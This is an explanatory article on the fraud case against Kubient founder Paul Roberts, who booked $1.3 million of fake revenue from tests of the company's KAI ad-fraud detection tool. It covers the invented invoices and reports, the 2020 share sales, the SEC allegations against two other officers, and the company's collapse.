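# The fraud case against Kubient founder Paul Roberts over the KAI ad-fraud detection tool

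## Kubient, its KAI tool and the contracts of October 2019

Kubient was a small New York advertising-technology company that sold shares to the public in 2020 on the strength of KAI (Kubient Artificial Intelligence), a machine-learning tool for detecting fraudulent advertising traffic. Its founder, Paul Roberts, booked $1.3 million in revenue from KAI tests that never took place. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud on 16 September 2024 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Charged And Pleads Guilty*). On 20 March 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*).

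The fullest account of the deal behind the case is in the charging document, *Information* (2024), filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Prosecutors file a criminal information without a grand jury indictment, commonly because the defendant has already agreed to plead guilty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued Roberts on the same day and gave much the same account. Kubient's own filings from 2020 contain cash figures that can be used to check parts of both accounts.

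### Advertising auctions, bots and KAI

When someone opens a web page or an app, software often auctions the advertising space on it while the page is still loading. Publishers, such as website operators and app developers, sell the space. Advertisers bid for a single impression, which is one display of one advertisement, and the winner's ad appears on the page. All this happens within about 300 milliseconds, a window the industry calls the bid stream. Because each auction concerns one particular viewer, advertisers can target the kind of person they want to reach.

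Buyers and sellers usually work through different platforms. Kubient's main product, the Audience Cloud, put both on one marketplace, and Kubient kept the difference between what advertisers paid and what publishers received.

Advertisers in this market pay for impressions, and an impression counts whether or not a person saw the ad. Fraudsters exploit this by displaying ads on fake websites or to bots (programs that pass for human visitors) to inflate traffic. The advertiser pays for the extra impressions and gets nothing for them, because bots don't buy anything. A draft of Kubient's *Registration Statement* (2020) for its second share sale cited a Forrester Research estimate that this fraud cost advertisers $42 billion in 2019. Kubient stood to benefit from a large estimate, but the problem was real and predated the company.

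Kubient pitched KAI as a way to catch the fraud before the advertiser paid. It told investors that other tools found fraud only after the purchase, by which time whoever ran the bot could change its fingerprint and send it back in. KAI would analyze bid-stream data and flag suspicious traffic within the 300 milliseconds. Kubient said it had trained the tool with statistical and machine-learning algorithms to detect several types of fraud, including user, device and content fraud. Customers could use KAI within the Audience Cloud or install it on another company's trading platform.

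KAI existed. The U.S. Attorney's Office described it as an artificial intelligence tool that Kubient had developed, and Kubient's staff ran the company's own data through it. Before October 2019, Kubient had never charged anyone for KAI or booked any stand-alone revenue from it. The tests that might have provided an outside assessment of how well KAI worked never took place.

### Kubient in the autumn of 2019

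In the first nine months of 2019 Kubient had net revenue of $161,828 and a net loss of almost $3 million. On 30 September it had $2,182 in cash, according to its quarterly report to the SEC for the third quarter of 2020 (*Form 10-Q*, 2020). It relied on borrowed money, selling investors $2.5 million of notes convertible into shares between April and June and another $1.1 million in October and November. In late November a supplier sued it over an unpaid bill of $20,764.

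The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) against Roberts adds that Kubient had tried and failed to attract private equity funds, so it planned an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. For the IPO to succeed, the SEC alleged, Kubient needed to show that KAI detected fraud and that someone would pay for it.

Before a company can sell new shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. The form describes the company's business and risks and contains its financial statements. Investors in a company as small and new as Kubient have little other information. Kubient filed its first draft on 26 November 2019, about a month after it signed the KAI contracts, and completed its IPO in August 2020. It sold more shares that December, in what the case documents call the secondary offering.

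Roberts was not chief executive when he signed the contracts or when Kubient went public, though headlines about the case call him the former CEO. He founded the company in May 2017 and ran it until 15 May 2019, when Peter Bordes took over as chief executive. Roberts then became chief strategy officer and president while remaining chairman. He became interim chief executive when Bordes resigned on 31 October 2020, and full chief executive in December 2021. Just before the IPO he owned about 57 percent of the company, which is probably a better guide to his position than his titles.

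### Three contracts and six invoices

In late October 2019 Roberts negotiated and signed three contracts with another advertising-technology firm and one of its affiliates. In their court papers, the prosecutors call the firm "Company-1" and the SEC calls the pair "the Customers", without naming either company.

Two of the agreements were the KAI contracts, one with Company-1 and one with the affiliate. The customers were to send Kubient raw data on their advertising, and Kubient was to "process and score post impression data" with KAI and report its findings. Post-impression data concerns ads that have already run. Even if all parties had kept to the contracts, the work would have tested only whether KAI could detect fraud afterward, not whether it could filter it out in a split second, as Kubient was advertising.

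The contracts charged for every thousand impressions that KAI scanned, a rate known in advertising as CPM (cost per mille). Company-1 was to pay $0.13 per thousand on at most 2.4 billion impressions a month, and the affiliate $0.07 per thousand on at most 3 billion. Over the three months of the contracts, October to December 2019, Company-1 would pay at most $936,000 and the affiliate at most $630,000, or $1,566,000 together.

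Under the third agreement, the data services contract, Kubient was to pay Company-1 $500,000 a month for the same three months, $1.5 million in all. The total payments due in each direction differed by $66,000. Kubient would provide a file of customer records, and Company-1 would match it against its own and its partners' data so that Kubient could sort people into audiences for advertisers. The SEC describes both Customers as selling data to Kubient, but the prosecutors, who describe the contracts in more detail, identify only Company-1 as a seller.

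The U.S. Attorney's Office charged that neither side did any of the work, unlike in an honest deal where two companies buy from each other for similar sums. According to prosecutors, Company-1 and its affiliate never sent data for KAI to scan, and Company-1 never supplied the data services.

On 8 November 2019, about a week after the signing, Roberts nonetheless emailed Company-1 asking for $497,080.12 for KAI's October activity. Over the following weeks he dictated the figures for six invoices to an employee, and he sent the invoices to Company-1 on 27 December and 10 January 2020.

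| Month of service | Customer | Impressions billed | CPM | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Company-1 | 1,788,651,134 | $0.13 | $232,524.65 |
| October 2019 | Affiliate | 2,359,134,934 | $0.07 | $165,139.45 |
| November 2019 | Company-1 | 2,001,817,100 | $0.13 | $260,236.22 |
| November 2019 | Affiliate | 2,816,008,468 | $0.07 | $197,120.59 |
| December 2019 | Company-1 | 2,127,124,001 | $0.13 | $276,526.12 |
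| December 2019 | Affiliate | 2,411,300,000 | $0.07 | $168,791.00 |
| Total | | 13,504,035,637 | | $1,300,338.03 |

Roberts had made up the impression counts, but the arithmetic on all six lines is correct, which makes them look like the output of a meter. On the first line, for example, 1,788,651,134 impressions at $0.13 per thousand come to $232,524.65. The October figures still show a sign of the invention. The two October invoices total $397,664.10, which is, to the cent, 80 percent of the sum he had asked for on 8 November. A real count of billions of impressions would be very unlikely to fall by exactly a fifth between one bill and the next.

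### The payments

Prosecutors listed six wire transfers between January and November 2020. The last column of the table below shows the net amount Kubient had received from these transfers after each one.

| Date | Company-1 to Kubient | Kubient to Company-1 | Kubient's running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2020 | $855,020.91 | | +$855,020.91 |
| 31 January 2020 | | $255,019 | +$600,001.91 |
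| 28 February 2020 | | $100,000 | +$500,001.91 |
| 26 August 2020 | | $500,000 | +$1.91 |
| 4 November 2020 | | $445,317 | −$445,315.09 |
| 6 November 2020 | $445,317.12 | | +$2.03 |
| Total | $1,300,338.03 | $1,300,336 | +$2.03 |

After ten months, Kubient had received $2.03 more from Company-1 than it had paid. By November, it had paid Company-1 almost $200,000 less than the $1.5 million in the data services contract. Its payments tracked the KAI invoices rather than the contract price.

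The order of the transfers also mattered to Kubient. It ended 2019 with $33,785 in the bank, so it could not have paid first. Company-1's January wire covered the October and November invoices, and Kubient sent back $355,019 of it by the end of February. It kept the other $500,000 for six months while it prepared to go public. Kubient's *Form 10-Q* (2020) for the second quarter shows that its cash was down to $45,115 by 30 June 2020. It returned the $500,000 on 26 August, twelve days after the IPO closed, so the money almost certainly came from the new shareholders. Kubient paid first for the December invoices. It wired $445,317, and two days later Company-1 wired back the same amount plus twelve cents, which was the exact total of the two bills.

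### Why none of it was revenue

Company-1 really did pay Kubient $1.3 million, so it may seem strange that booking the money was fraud. The reason lies in the accounting standard for revenue in the United States, known as ASC 606. Kubient set out its five steps in its own filings:

1. Identify a contract with a customer.
2. Identify what the company has promised to do under it (the "performance obligations").
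3. Determine the price.
4. Allocate the price to the promises.
5. Record revenue when, or as, the company fulfills them.

On paper, the KAI contracts meet the first four steps. There were signed agreements, the promise was to scan data and report on it, and the price followed from the CPM and the number of impressions. Whether Kubient could record the revenue depends on the fifth step. Kubient told investors that it fulfilled its promise when it finished a scan and delivered a report to the customer. By that test it had earned nothing, because it had received no data, scanned none and delivered no report. Payment doesn't change this. A company paid in advance owes the customer either the service or a refund, and it records a liability until it has done the work. Kubient knew the rule and applied it elsewhere, as the same quarterly report lists $15,000 of such liabilities for work it had yet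 to do.

Kubient instead recorded the whole $1,300,338 as revenue in the first quarter of 2020, when its ordinary business brought in $81,575. The contracts covered the last three months of 2019, but Kubient said the reports had gone out in 2020.

The other half of the swap, Kubient's $1.5 million data purchase, hardly affected the results because the company recorded it as an asset and spread its cost over five years. The note on that asset refers to "third-party data" without naming the seller, but the payments listed there match those to Company-1 to the dollar. Kubient therefore recorded the swapped money as income in a single quarter but as an expense over twenty. It reported a net loss of $58,098 for the first quarter of 2020. Without the KAI revenue, the loss would have been more than $1.3 million.

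An independent accounting firm audited Kubient's annual financial statements and reviewed its quarterly ones. Auditors ask for evidence that a sale took place, and they also have executives sign a management representation letter stating that the accounts are complete and that the signers know of no fraud. Kubient's audit committee, a group of directors chaired by Grainne Coen, oversaw the company's financial reporting and dealt with the audit firm. The finance chief, Joshua Weiss, dealt with the auditors day to day. He joined on 23 December 2019, about two months after Roberts signed the contracts. Coen and Weiss are defendants in a second SEC *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), which concerns what they did after a colleague raised the alarm in December 2020.

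When Roberts asked for the first invoices on 12 November 2019, the employee who was to create them warned him that "the audit will demand to see a report justifying the KAI activity". Roberts replied that he would tell the customers to send the data. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he made no effort to get the data, and the following spring he had employees fabricate the reports.

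## Fabricated test reports and the two share sales of 2020

According to the SEC, an employee who co-developed KAI warned Roberts on 12 November 2019 that the auditors would want proof of the tool's scans. He agreed to create the invoices but insisted, "We need the data for October from them that we can check". Roberts replied that he understood the issue and would sort it out.

Two days later he asked another employee to set up two online storage folders, one named for Company-1 and one for its affiliate. He said two new clients would be sending "a large amount of ad impression bid data". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Roberts never meant to get any data and only wanted it to look as though some was coming. Its charging document quotes many of these messages.

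### Kubient's own data in the customers' folders

Kubient planned to record the revenue in the first quarter of 2020, so Roberts needed something to show the audit firm by 31 March. A colleague, whom prosecutors do not name but the SEC identifies as finance chief Joshua Weiss, asked him for documents on 30 January, 6 February and 14 February. On 14 February the colleague added, "its gonna be 3/31 before we know it". Roberts answered, "doing my best man".

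On 19 February Roberts told the employee who had set up the folders to fill them with Kubient's own data, saying that an investor wanted to see how KAI would analyze ads that had already run. The employee copied in data from other Kubient customers. The next day Roberts wrote to the finance chief that Company-1's data "was delivered". The finance chief asked whether Kubient had scanned it, and Roberts replied, "Today that will happen."

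More than two weeks passed before Roberts asked anyone to scan the data. On 6 March he sent the folders to the employee who prepared KAI's reports. The employee noticed that the data contained fields showing KAI had already processed it, and that the files for the two customers were identical. Roberts ignored both points. On 12 March the employee told him again that the data was the same, and Roberts again asked for the report.

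The report Roberts received that day was poor evidence because it covered only November and December and did not separate the two customers. The KAI contracts called for six sets of results, one for each customer in each of three months. Roberts had the duplicate data in Company-1's folder replaced, and a week later he sent the finance chief a screenshot of the report anyway. The finance chief asked whether he would also be getting October. Roberts said he just needed an hour to put it all "in a clean format".

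### "There is no data"

On 24 March, a week before the deadline, Roberts gave up on scanning. He emailed impression totals and fraud rates to the employee who prepared the reports and asked for two new reports based on those figures, one for each customer. He said he needed them as samples for the "bankers road show", the round of presentations a company gives to potential investors before an IPO.

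| Month | Customer | Impressions "scanned" | Difference from invoice | Invented fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Company-1 | 2,235,813,918 | +25% | 22% |
| October 2019 | Affiliate | 2,948,918,668 | +25% | 31% |
| November 2019 | Company-1 | 2,001,817,100 | none | 19% |
| November 2019 | Affiliate | 2,816,008,468 | none | 33% |
| December 2019 | Company-1 | 2,127,124,001 | none | 28% |
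| December 2019 | Affiliate | 2,411,300,000 | none | 28% |

The invented rates average about 27 percent when weighted by impressions, close to the estimate Kubient cited to investors that advertisers lose 25 percent of their spending to fraud. Whether or not Roberts had that estimate in mind, his figures would not have looked odd to someone who knew the industry.

KAI's reports also broke fraud down by type, so the employee asked Roberts for the raw data behind his percentages. Roberts replied, "there is no data - I just need sample reports to present", and added that any percentages would do. The employee based the breakdown on trends in Kubient's own traffic and sent both reports the same day.

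Roberts's cover story was plausible because companies often show investors sample reports with made-up numbers, and an employee asked to produce one has no particular reason to object. A sample becomes false evidence when someone gives it to an auditor as the result of a real scan. According to prosecutors, Roberts passed these reports to the finance chief for the audit firm and never used them for bankers or investors.

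### The October totals

On 25 March the finance chief noticed that the October totals in the reports did not match the invoices. Prosecutors do not explain the mismatch, but a calculation from the figures in their charging document shows where the totals came from. Each is the invoiced number plus exactly 25 percent, rounded to a whole impression:

- **Company-1:** 1,788,651,134 × 1.25 = 2,235,813,918 impressions, which at $0.13 per thousand cost $290,655.81.
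- **Affiliate:** 2,359,134,934 × 1.25 = 2,948,918,668 impressions, which at $0.07 per thousand cost $206,424.31.

These add up to $497,080.12, the amount Roberts first demanded for October in his email of 8 November 2019. He later billed a fifth less. In March he seems to have reused his original October figures and forgotten the reduction.

Weiss, the finance chief, asked Roberts whether he should change the October totals in the reports to match the invoices. Roberts said yes, and Weiss made the change, removing more than a billion impressions from what was supposed to be KAI's count. If KAI had really scanned the data, the mismatch would have meant that either the count or the bill was wrong, and changing the count could not have shown which. Weiss had been a senior audit manager at a national auditing firm, and the SEC faults him for making the change "instead of inquiring further". It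 does not allege that he knew at this point that the scans had never happened. He settled with the SEC in July 2026 without admitting its account of his conduct, according to its *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings Pursuant to Rule 102(e)(3)* (2026).

On 26 March the finance chief emailed the altered reports to the audit firm, copying Roberts, and wrote, "Attached are the results of our scan." In May he sent the auditors a memo justifying the accounting and stating that Kubient had received the customers' data. The SEC says he was relying on false information from Roberts.

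Kubient could book the revenue only after it had delivered the reports, so on 1 June the finance chief asked Roberts whether they had gone out. "yes they did get sent," Roberts answered. When asked whether the customers had replied, he first said there had been "nothing of merit", and then that they had not responded to that email at all. Kubient had never sent the customers anything, including the fabricated reports.

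### The "beta test" paragraph

Kubient publicly filed its registration statement for the IPO on 2 July 2020, just after the audit firm finished reviewing the first-quarter accounts. Roberts had written a new paragraph about KAI into the working draft, and he added parts of it, including its most striking number, on 1 July. The paragraph appeared twice in the filed statement, and almost every sentence in it was false.

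Roberts wrote that in the first quarter of 2020 "two large enterprise clients" had beta-tested KAI "in a live isolated environment". The clients were Company-1 and its affiliate, though readers would probably have assumed they were unconnected. Neither took part in a beta test, and Kubient had billed them for October to December 2019, not the first quarter of 2020.

He wrote next that Kubient had taken in "hundreds of millions of rows of data in real-time", but it had received no rows from either customer. The claim also doesn't match the invoices, which were for 13.5 billion impressions, unless each row covered a dozen impressions or more.

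Roberts said the test had given the clients "the ability to prevent the purchase of non human or fraudulent advertising traffic". But the contracts covered only ads that had already run, so even a real test could not have prevented any purchases.

Roberts also claimed that KAI had caught "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than the tools the two clients already used, or four times as much. To measure that, Kubient would have had to run KAI and those tools on the same traffic, but it had no traffic from either client. The fabricated reports, as prosecutors describe them, had no figures for any rival tool, so Roberts appears to have made up the 300 percent figure separately.

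In the rest of the paragraph, which depended on the same missing data, Roberts wrote that the large volume of data had improved Kubient's algorithms and that the test had been "invaluable" as a trial of the system under heavy load.

Others repeated the claim with different figures. On a call with investors on 23 September 2020, Peter Bordes, then chief executive, put the improvement at "approximately 30% more", according to AlphaStreet's *Kubient, Inc. (KBNT) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020). The transcriber may have dropped a zero. Prosecutors did not suggest that Bordes knew the test was invented. A promotional item, Newsfile's *Kubient's Promising Ad-Tech Potential Earns Coverage*, credited KAI with a 32 percent reduction in ad fraud for "a global marketing company" in a beta test in the same quarter.

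### Whether KAI worked

The fabricated reports do not prove that KAI was useless. Prosecutors charged Roberts with misrepresenting how effective it was, but they relied on the fact that the test never took place and gave no measurements of the software's accuracy. In March, the employee who prepared the reports found that KAI did run on Kubient's own data. It therefore produced results, but they were not necessarily right.

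Kubient did point to one real-world success, announcing in October 2020 that KAI had detected Wease.IM, a scheme that tricked advertising platforms into buying fake traffic (Kubient, 2020). The company listed Amazon, Adobe and Verizon Media among the victims. Roberts told investors the next month that no other vendor had been able to prevent the sale of this traffic. These are the company's own claims, and Roberts had already invented one test of the same product, so they are weak evidence without outside confirmation.

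Kubient reported $1,300,338 in revenue from contracts to scan customers' data with KAI in the first nine months of 2020. All of that revenue was false, and Kubient had earned nothing from any other such contract.

### The initial public offering

In the registration statement, Kubient reported net revenue of $1,381,913 for the first quarter of 2020, up 2,333 percent from $56,806 a year earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to "beta testing of KAI". Without the KAI revenue, growth would have been 44 percent. In the first draft of the statement, seven months earlier, Kubient had told the SEC only that it was "hopeful" its revenues would increase.

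On the day of the filing, Roberts and others signed a management representation letter to the audit firm. They stated that Kubient had properly recorded all material transactions, that they knew of no fraud involving management, and that the company had complied with its contracts wherever a breach would materially affect the accounts. In Roberts's case, all three statements were false. Such a letter can help an auditor who has missed something, because executives may hesitate to sign it, but it offers little protection against an executive who fabricated the evidence.

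Kubient filed investor slides on 30 July in which it called KAI the industry's first system for stopping ad fraud before the bid and highlighted KAI's revenue. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 August, and the IPO closed two days later. Kubient sold 2.5 million units at $5 each, raising $12.5 million before costs and about $10.6 million after. Each unit consisted of one share and one warrant, which gave the buyer the right to buy another share for $5.50.

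Prosecutors say that neither this offering nor the one in December would have been possible without Roberts's lies. The SEC is slightly more cautious, alleging that the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, would likely have refused to handle the IPO had they known the truth. That claim can't be tested, but it is easy to believe because Kubient actually had little revenue, no paying customer for its flagship product and almost no cash.

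### The autumn of 2020 and the secondary offering

Roberts led his first investor call as interim chief executive on 12 November. In that day's results release, Kubient (2020) quoted him crediting "the success of our initial beta tests" for rising demand for KAI. On the call he spoke of "tremendous early success", according to Statementdog's transcript, *Kubient Inc (KBNT) 2020 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. An analyst from Maxim Group, one of the IPO's two lead underwriters, said first-quarter revenue had been "a little inflated" by the two beta tests, "which were apparently very successful". He meant that the income was unlikely to recur, and evidently believed it was real.

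Roberts also told the callers that Kubient would launch KAI as a stand-alone product by the end of the year. In its quarterly report, filed the next day, Kubient said it had made KAI available in that form in the third quarter, which had ended six weeks earlier.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's top executives to certify its periodic reports, so Roberts, as chief executive, now had to vouch for that report personally. In one certification he stated that, to his knowledge, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presented the company's finances. He also stated that he had told the auditors and the audit committee of any fraud involving management, however small. In a second certification he stated that the report complied fully with the law. The day before, he had signed another representation letter to the audit firm, with the same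 three assurances as in July.

In a draft registration statement dated 17 December, Kubient proposed a second sale, of about 2.1 million shares at an assumed price of $7.25, the latest market price. It filed the final version on 21 December, still including the beta test and the 300 percent claim. The sale opened on 22 December, the same day the co-developer discovered whose data was in the folders. The shares sold for $5.10 each, about 30 percent below the price in the draft. When the offering closed on 28 December, Kubient (2020) announced that it had sold 3,529,411 shares and the underwriters had taken another 529,411. The sale raised $20.7 million, or about $18.8 million after costs.

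Kubient booked no further revenue from the KAI contracts, so the false $1,300,338 made up a smaller share of the total as other sales grew:

| Where investors saw the figure | Period | Reported net revenue | False share | Net revenue without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO registration statement | First quarter of 2020 | $1,381,913 | 94% | $81,575 |
| Third-quarter report and secondary offering | First nine months of 2020 | $1,753,851 | 74% | $453,513 |
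| Annual report, filed March 2021 | Full year 2020 | $2,900,029 | 45% | $1,599,691 |

The two offerings raised about $33 million, according to the SEC. Kubient paid Roberts a $250,000 bonus for each one. In the first quarter of 2021, holders of Kubient's warrants paid another $9.7 million to turn them into shares (Kubient, 2021).

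## The internal warning, the failed merger and the company's collapse

The registration statement for the secondary offering took effect on 22 December 2020. That day the co-developer of KAI, the employee who had warned Roberts about the audit thirteen months earlier, opened the two folders that were supposed to hold data from Company-1 and its affiliate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he found files extracted from Kubient's own systems, with data from partners that had no connection to Company-1.

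The co-developer first tried finance chief Joshua Weiss, saying the matter was urgent, but Weiss replied that he was too busy to talk, the SEC alleges. That evening the co-developer messaged Grainne Coen, the audit committee chair: "Urgent we need to talk now, as member of audit committee." By the SEC's account, he told her by phone that Kubient had not scanned the customers' data and that the folders contained other customers' data. He asked whether this could be fraud and said Kubient might have to restate its earnings, which means correcting published accounts. Coen answered that "we could all get fired".

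The remark looks bad, but it could mean either that she wanted the matter kept quiet or that she saw how serious it was. She discussed the news the same day with Roberts, Weiss and Kubient's outside securities lawyer. Calling the lawyer was sensible, but telling Roberts was riskier because he had negotiated and signed the contracts in question and now knew that someone had looked in the folders.

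Coen and Weiss had signed the offering documents on 21 December, before either of them heard the warning. The SEC's main complaint about the share sale is therefore that they failed to correct the documents afterward. They had some time to do so because the sale did not close until 28 December, but Kubient made no corrections.

### The offer of a free rescan

On 23 December Weiss asked Roberts whether someone could have replaced the files in the Company-1 folder with Kubient's data and forgotten to rename the folder. "Very very possible," Roberts answered. He did not mention that in February he had told an employee to put Kubient's data there. If someone had swapped the files later, KAI might still have scanned the right data at the time, and the revenue might still have been legitimate.

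Roberts also spoke to an employee of Company-1 for about ten minutes that day. The U.S. Attorney's Office charged that he got this person to help with the cover-up. On 28 December, the day the share sale closed, Weiss asked for news of "last weeks fiasco", and Roberts said he had a solution in place and would start sending emails.

He sent the important email on 29 December to the same Company-1 employee, copying in Weiss. "If you recall, we ran a 90 day test", he wrote, adding that an internal review had found that the data used in the test might not have come from Company-1 or its affiliate. He offered to have Kubient rescan their data free of charge or provide some other solution. A few hours later the employee replied that Company-1 had received "a ton of value" from Kubient's team and did not need a rescan. Prosecutors say that he and the employee both knew Kubient had provided nothing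 of legitimate value under the KAI contracts.

The reply did not justify the accounting, although to someone outside the scheme it might have looked like a satisfied customer closing the matter. Roberts's email, which Weiss had received, had quietly dropped the theory that someone swapped the files afterward and suggested instead that the test itself had used the wrong data. Under ASC 606, a scan of the wrong data would not count, so the $1.3 million would have been in doubt even if the cover story had been true.

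### What the auditor heard

In May 2020, Weiss had written the memo that justified booking the revenue. The SEC alleges that after the December warning he did no new analysis and did not tell the audit firm that the memo was wrong or to disregard the KAI reports he had sent. The SEC also alleges that neither he nor Coen tried to establish whether the customers had ever sent any data, how Kubient could have scanned the wrong files, or whether it had ever delivered a report. They could easily have checked delivery by requesting the emails that supposedly accompanied the reports to the two customers, and would have found that there were none.

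Coen put the matter before the audit committee. She circulated an agenda for a meeting on 7 January 2021 that listed the KAI transactions as the main topic, and she attached the emails between Roberts and Company-1. Coen and other committee members attended, as did Roberts. Weiss knew about the meeting but did not attend. The audit firm had attended every other committee meeting since at least May 2020, but the SEC says Coen neither invited it to this one nor told it about the meeting.

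The SEC then lays out a series of omissions and false answers running up to the annual report:

| Date in 2021 | Occasion | The SEC's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Audit committee discusses the KAI transactions | The auditor was absent and nobody prepared minutes |
| 16 March | Auditor interviews Coen for the year-end audit | Coen said she knew of no tips or complaints about financial reporting and no suspected fraud |
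| 19 March | Next committee meeting, with the auditor present | Weiss drafted minutes giving 10 November 2020 as the date of the last meeting, and Coen signed them |
| 29 March | Management representation letter | Weiss stated that he had received no communications about fraud, alleged fraud or suspected fraud |

The audit firm read the minutes as part of its work. Because there was no record of the January meeting and a later record did not mention it, the firm had no reason to ask what the committee had discussed.

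Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Weiss had missed the January meeting, and anyone who copied the date of the last meeting from the file of minutes would have written 10 November. That explanation is less plausible for Coen, who had called and attended the January meeting. Her alleged answers on 16 March are harder still to explain. She may have believed that Company-1's reply had settled the matter, but the auditor had asked whether she knew of any complaints, which would include a settled one.

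On the day of the January meeting, Kubient's board awarded Weiss an $82,500 performance bonus for 2020 and 10,000 shares for his work on the secondary offering. The shares were worth $51,000 at the offering price. The SEC counts these awards as money he obtained from the false statements.

Lawyers who advise boards especially noticed the claims against Coen, since audit committee chairs don't usually run a company's accounts. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges* interpreted the allegations to mean that both Coen and Weiss had to act, including by investigating the concern and reporting it to the auditors. Fenwick's *SEC Charges AI Co. Audit Cmte Chair with Failing to Adequately Investigate* advised directors who learn of serious misconduct to make sure the company responds and to take care not to withhold information from the auditors.

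### The answers of Weiss and Coen

The SEC (2026) announced in July 2026 that Weiss had settled the case without admitting the allegations. After the settlement, also in July, his lawyer, Paul Krieger, said Weiss had acted reasonably, in good faith and "in reliance on expert and legal advice".

The government's own papers partly support the defence. Kubient's outside lawyer learned of the problem on the first day, though the SEC does not say what advice the lawyer gave or how much Coen and Weiss had passed on. The U.S. Attorney's Office also listed Kubient's executives, directors and lawyers among the people from whom Roberts hid the truth after the warning. But even if Roberts deceived Weiss, Weiss could still have lied to others. He could have known that a colleague had raised the possibility of fraud, if Coen told him, without knowing that Roberts had invented the reports. The SEC alleges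 that she told him the customers' data had not been scanned, but it is less specific about whether she repeated the word "fraud".

The SEC's litigation continued after Weiss settled, and the claims against Coen remain allegations. Some of the SEC's own facts help her. She took the warning to a lawyer within hours and put it on a written agenda with the relevant emails attached, which would be odd if she meant to hide it. The missing invitation to the auditor, the minutes and her answers in March count against her.

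### The annual report of March 2021

Kubient filed its annual report for 2020 on 30 March 2021. The filing repeated the beta-test paragraph, including the 300 percent claim, and the statement that Kubient had delivered reports to the customers. Roberts, Weiss and Coen signed it. Roberts also signed two new Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. He had signed the representation letter to the audit firm the day before.

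He stated in that letter, but not in the ones he had signed in July and November, that the company's management had received no communications about alleged fraud. He signed it three months after the co-developer's call to Coen.

Kubient reported that its revenue had risen 1,533 percent from $177,635 in 2019. Without the KAI contracts, it would still have grown ninefold. In its earnings release, Kubient credited part of the increase to one new customer. The company had a real business, though it was small and loss-making, and could have survived removing $1.3 million in revenue from its accounts. But such a correction would also have revealed damaging information about the two share sales.

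Investors, who knew none of this, had pushed the share price to a peak of about $16.26 in February. Roberts's stake was worth more than $32 million at that price, but he never sold his shares.

### The merger with Adomni

The false revenue stayed in the accounts for another two and a half years. During that time Kubient looked for a partner, and on 24 May 2023 it agreed to merge with Adomni. Adomni, founded in 2015, sold advertising on digital billboards and other public screens, and said its network had more than 725,000 screens (Adomni, 2023).

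The companies chose a structure known as a reverse triangular merger. Kubient set up a new subsidiary, which was to merge into Adomni and disappear. Adomni would survive as a wholly owned subsidiary of Kubient, and its shareholders would exchange their shares for new Kubient ones. On paper Kubient was the buyer. In practice Adomni was taking over, as the terms in Kubient's *Form 8-K* (2023) make plain:

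- **Ownership:** Adomni's investors would hold about 74 percent of the combined company and Kubient's about 26 percent. Adomni's side could receive up to 5 percent more if revenue in 2023 was high enough.
- **Control:** Adomni would choose five of the seven directors. Its chief executive, Jonathan Gudai, would run the company, and Roberts would become chief strategy officer.
- **Name:** Kubient would rename itself Adomni.

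Kubient's contributions to the deal included a Nasdaq listing, which Adomni lacked, and some cash. Kubient lent Adomni $2 million at 7 percent interest on the day of signing. It could not demand repayment until 24 May 2026 at the earliest, and Adomni had to pay its senior lenders first.

In their joint announcement, the two companies also said they would use KAI to improve fraud prevention on Adomni's platforms, and Roberts praised Kubient's "proprietary technology". The companies did not repeat the 300 percent claim, but for a fuller account of the risks they referred investors to the registration statement of 21 December 2020, which includes it.

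The charges against Roberts do not link the fraud to the merger, though some summaries of the case do. The U.S. Attorney's Office charged a scheme that ended around March 2021, more than two years before the merger agreement, and the SEC based its complaint against him on the two share sales of 2020 and that year's financial reports. Neither accused him of defrauding Adomni or its shareholders. However, the fraud stayed hidden long enough that Adomni's shareholders came close to being paid in the stock of a company whose accounts were false.

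The merger depended on shareholder votes at both companies and on several other conditions, two of which soon became impossible to meet. Kubient's shares had to stay listed on Nasdaq continuously until closing, and the SEC had to clear a new registration statement for the shares that Adomni's investors would receive, which had to include audited accounts.

### The auditor's resignation

The first public sign of trouble came in August 2023, when Kubient missed the deadline for its second-quarter report, mainly because the audit firm had not finished its review, according to TheFly's *Kubient Receives Nasdaq Notice Regarding Late Form 10-Q Filing* (2023). Nasdaq sent a notice of noncompliance on 22 August, and Kubient (2023) announced it six days later. Late reports are fairly common among small companies, and nothing in the notice pointed to fraud.

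In September the audit firm resigned. It withdrew its reports on Kubient's accounts for 2020, 2021 and 2022, and declined to be associated with ten sets of quarterly figures, from the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023. The U.S. Attorney's Office said the firm did this "after learning of the fraudulent scheme", but did not name the firm or explain how it had found out, so it is unclear whether the co-developer's warning ever reached the auditors.

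The false revenue all fell in 2020, but the audit firm withdrew its later reports as well. Auditors rely on what executives tell them, and the firm now knew that Kubient's chief executive had given it fabricated evidence. The swap had probably also affected the later accounts, since Kubient was still expensing its data purchase.

On 20 September the board accepted the resignation and concluded that investors should no longer rely on any of those accounts. Two days later it put Roberts on paid leave while outside lawyers investigated for a special committee of directors. He stepped down as chairman the same day, and on 2 November he resigned from his remaining posts.

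### Delisting and bankruptcy

To keep its Nasdaq listing, Kubient would have needed a new audit firm willing to go back over three years of accounts at a company with little revenue. Kubient (2023) announced in November that its board had unanimously decided to leave the exchange because the cost of answering its noncompliance notices outweighed the benefits of staying.

The shares closed at about $0.10 on 16 November, their last day of trading on Nasdaq. Buyers in the two share sales of 2020 had paid about $5 a share. The price had fallen by more than 99 percent from its February 2021 peak.

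Kubient's Nasdaq listing was a condition of the merger, so once the company left the exchange, the deal could go ahead only if Adomni waived that condition. The agreement ended on 27 November, ten days after the delisting and about a month before either side could have withdrawn because of the delay. Whatever the formal ground, Kubient by then had neither a listing nor audited accounts to show.

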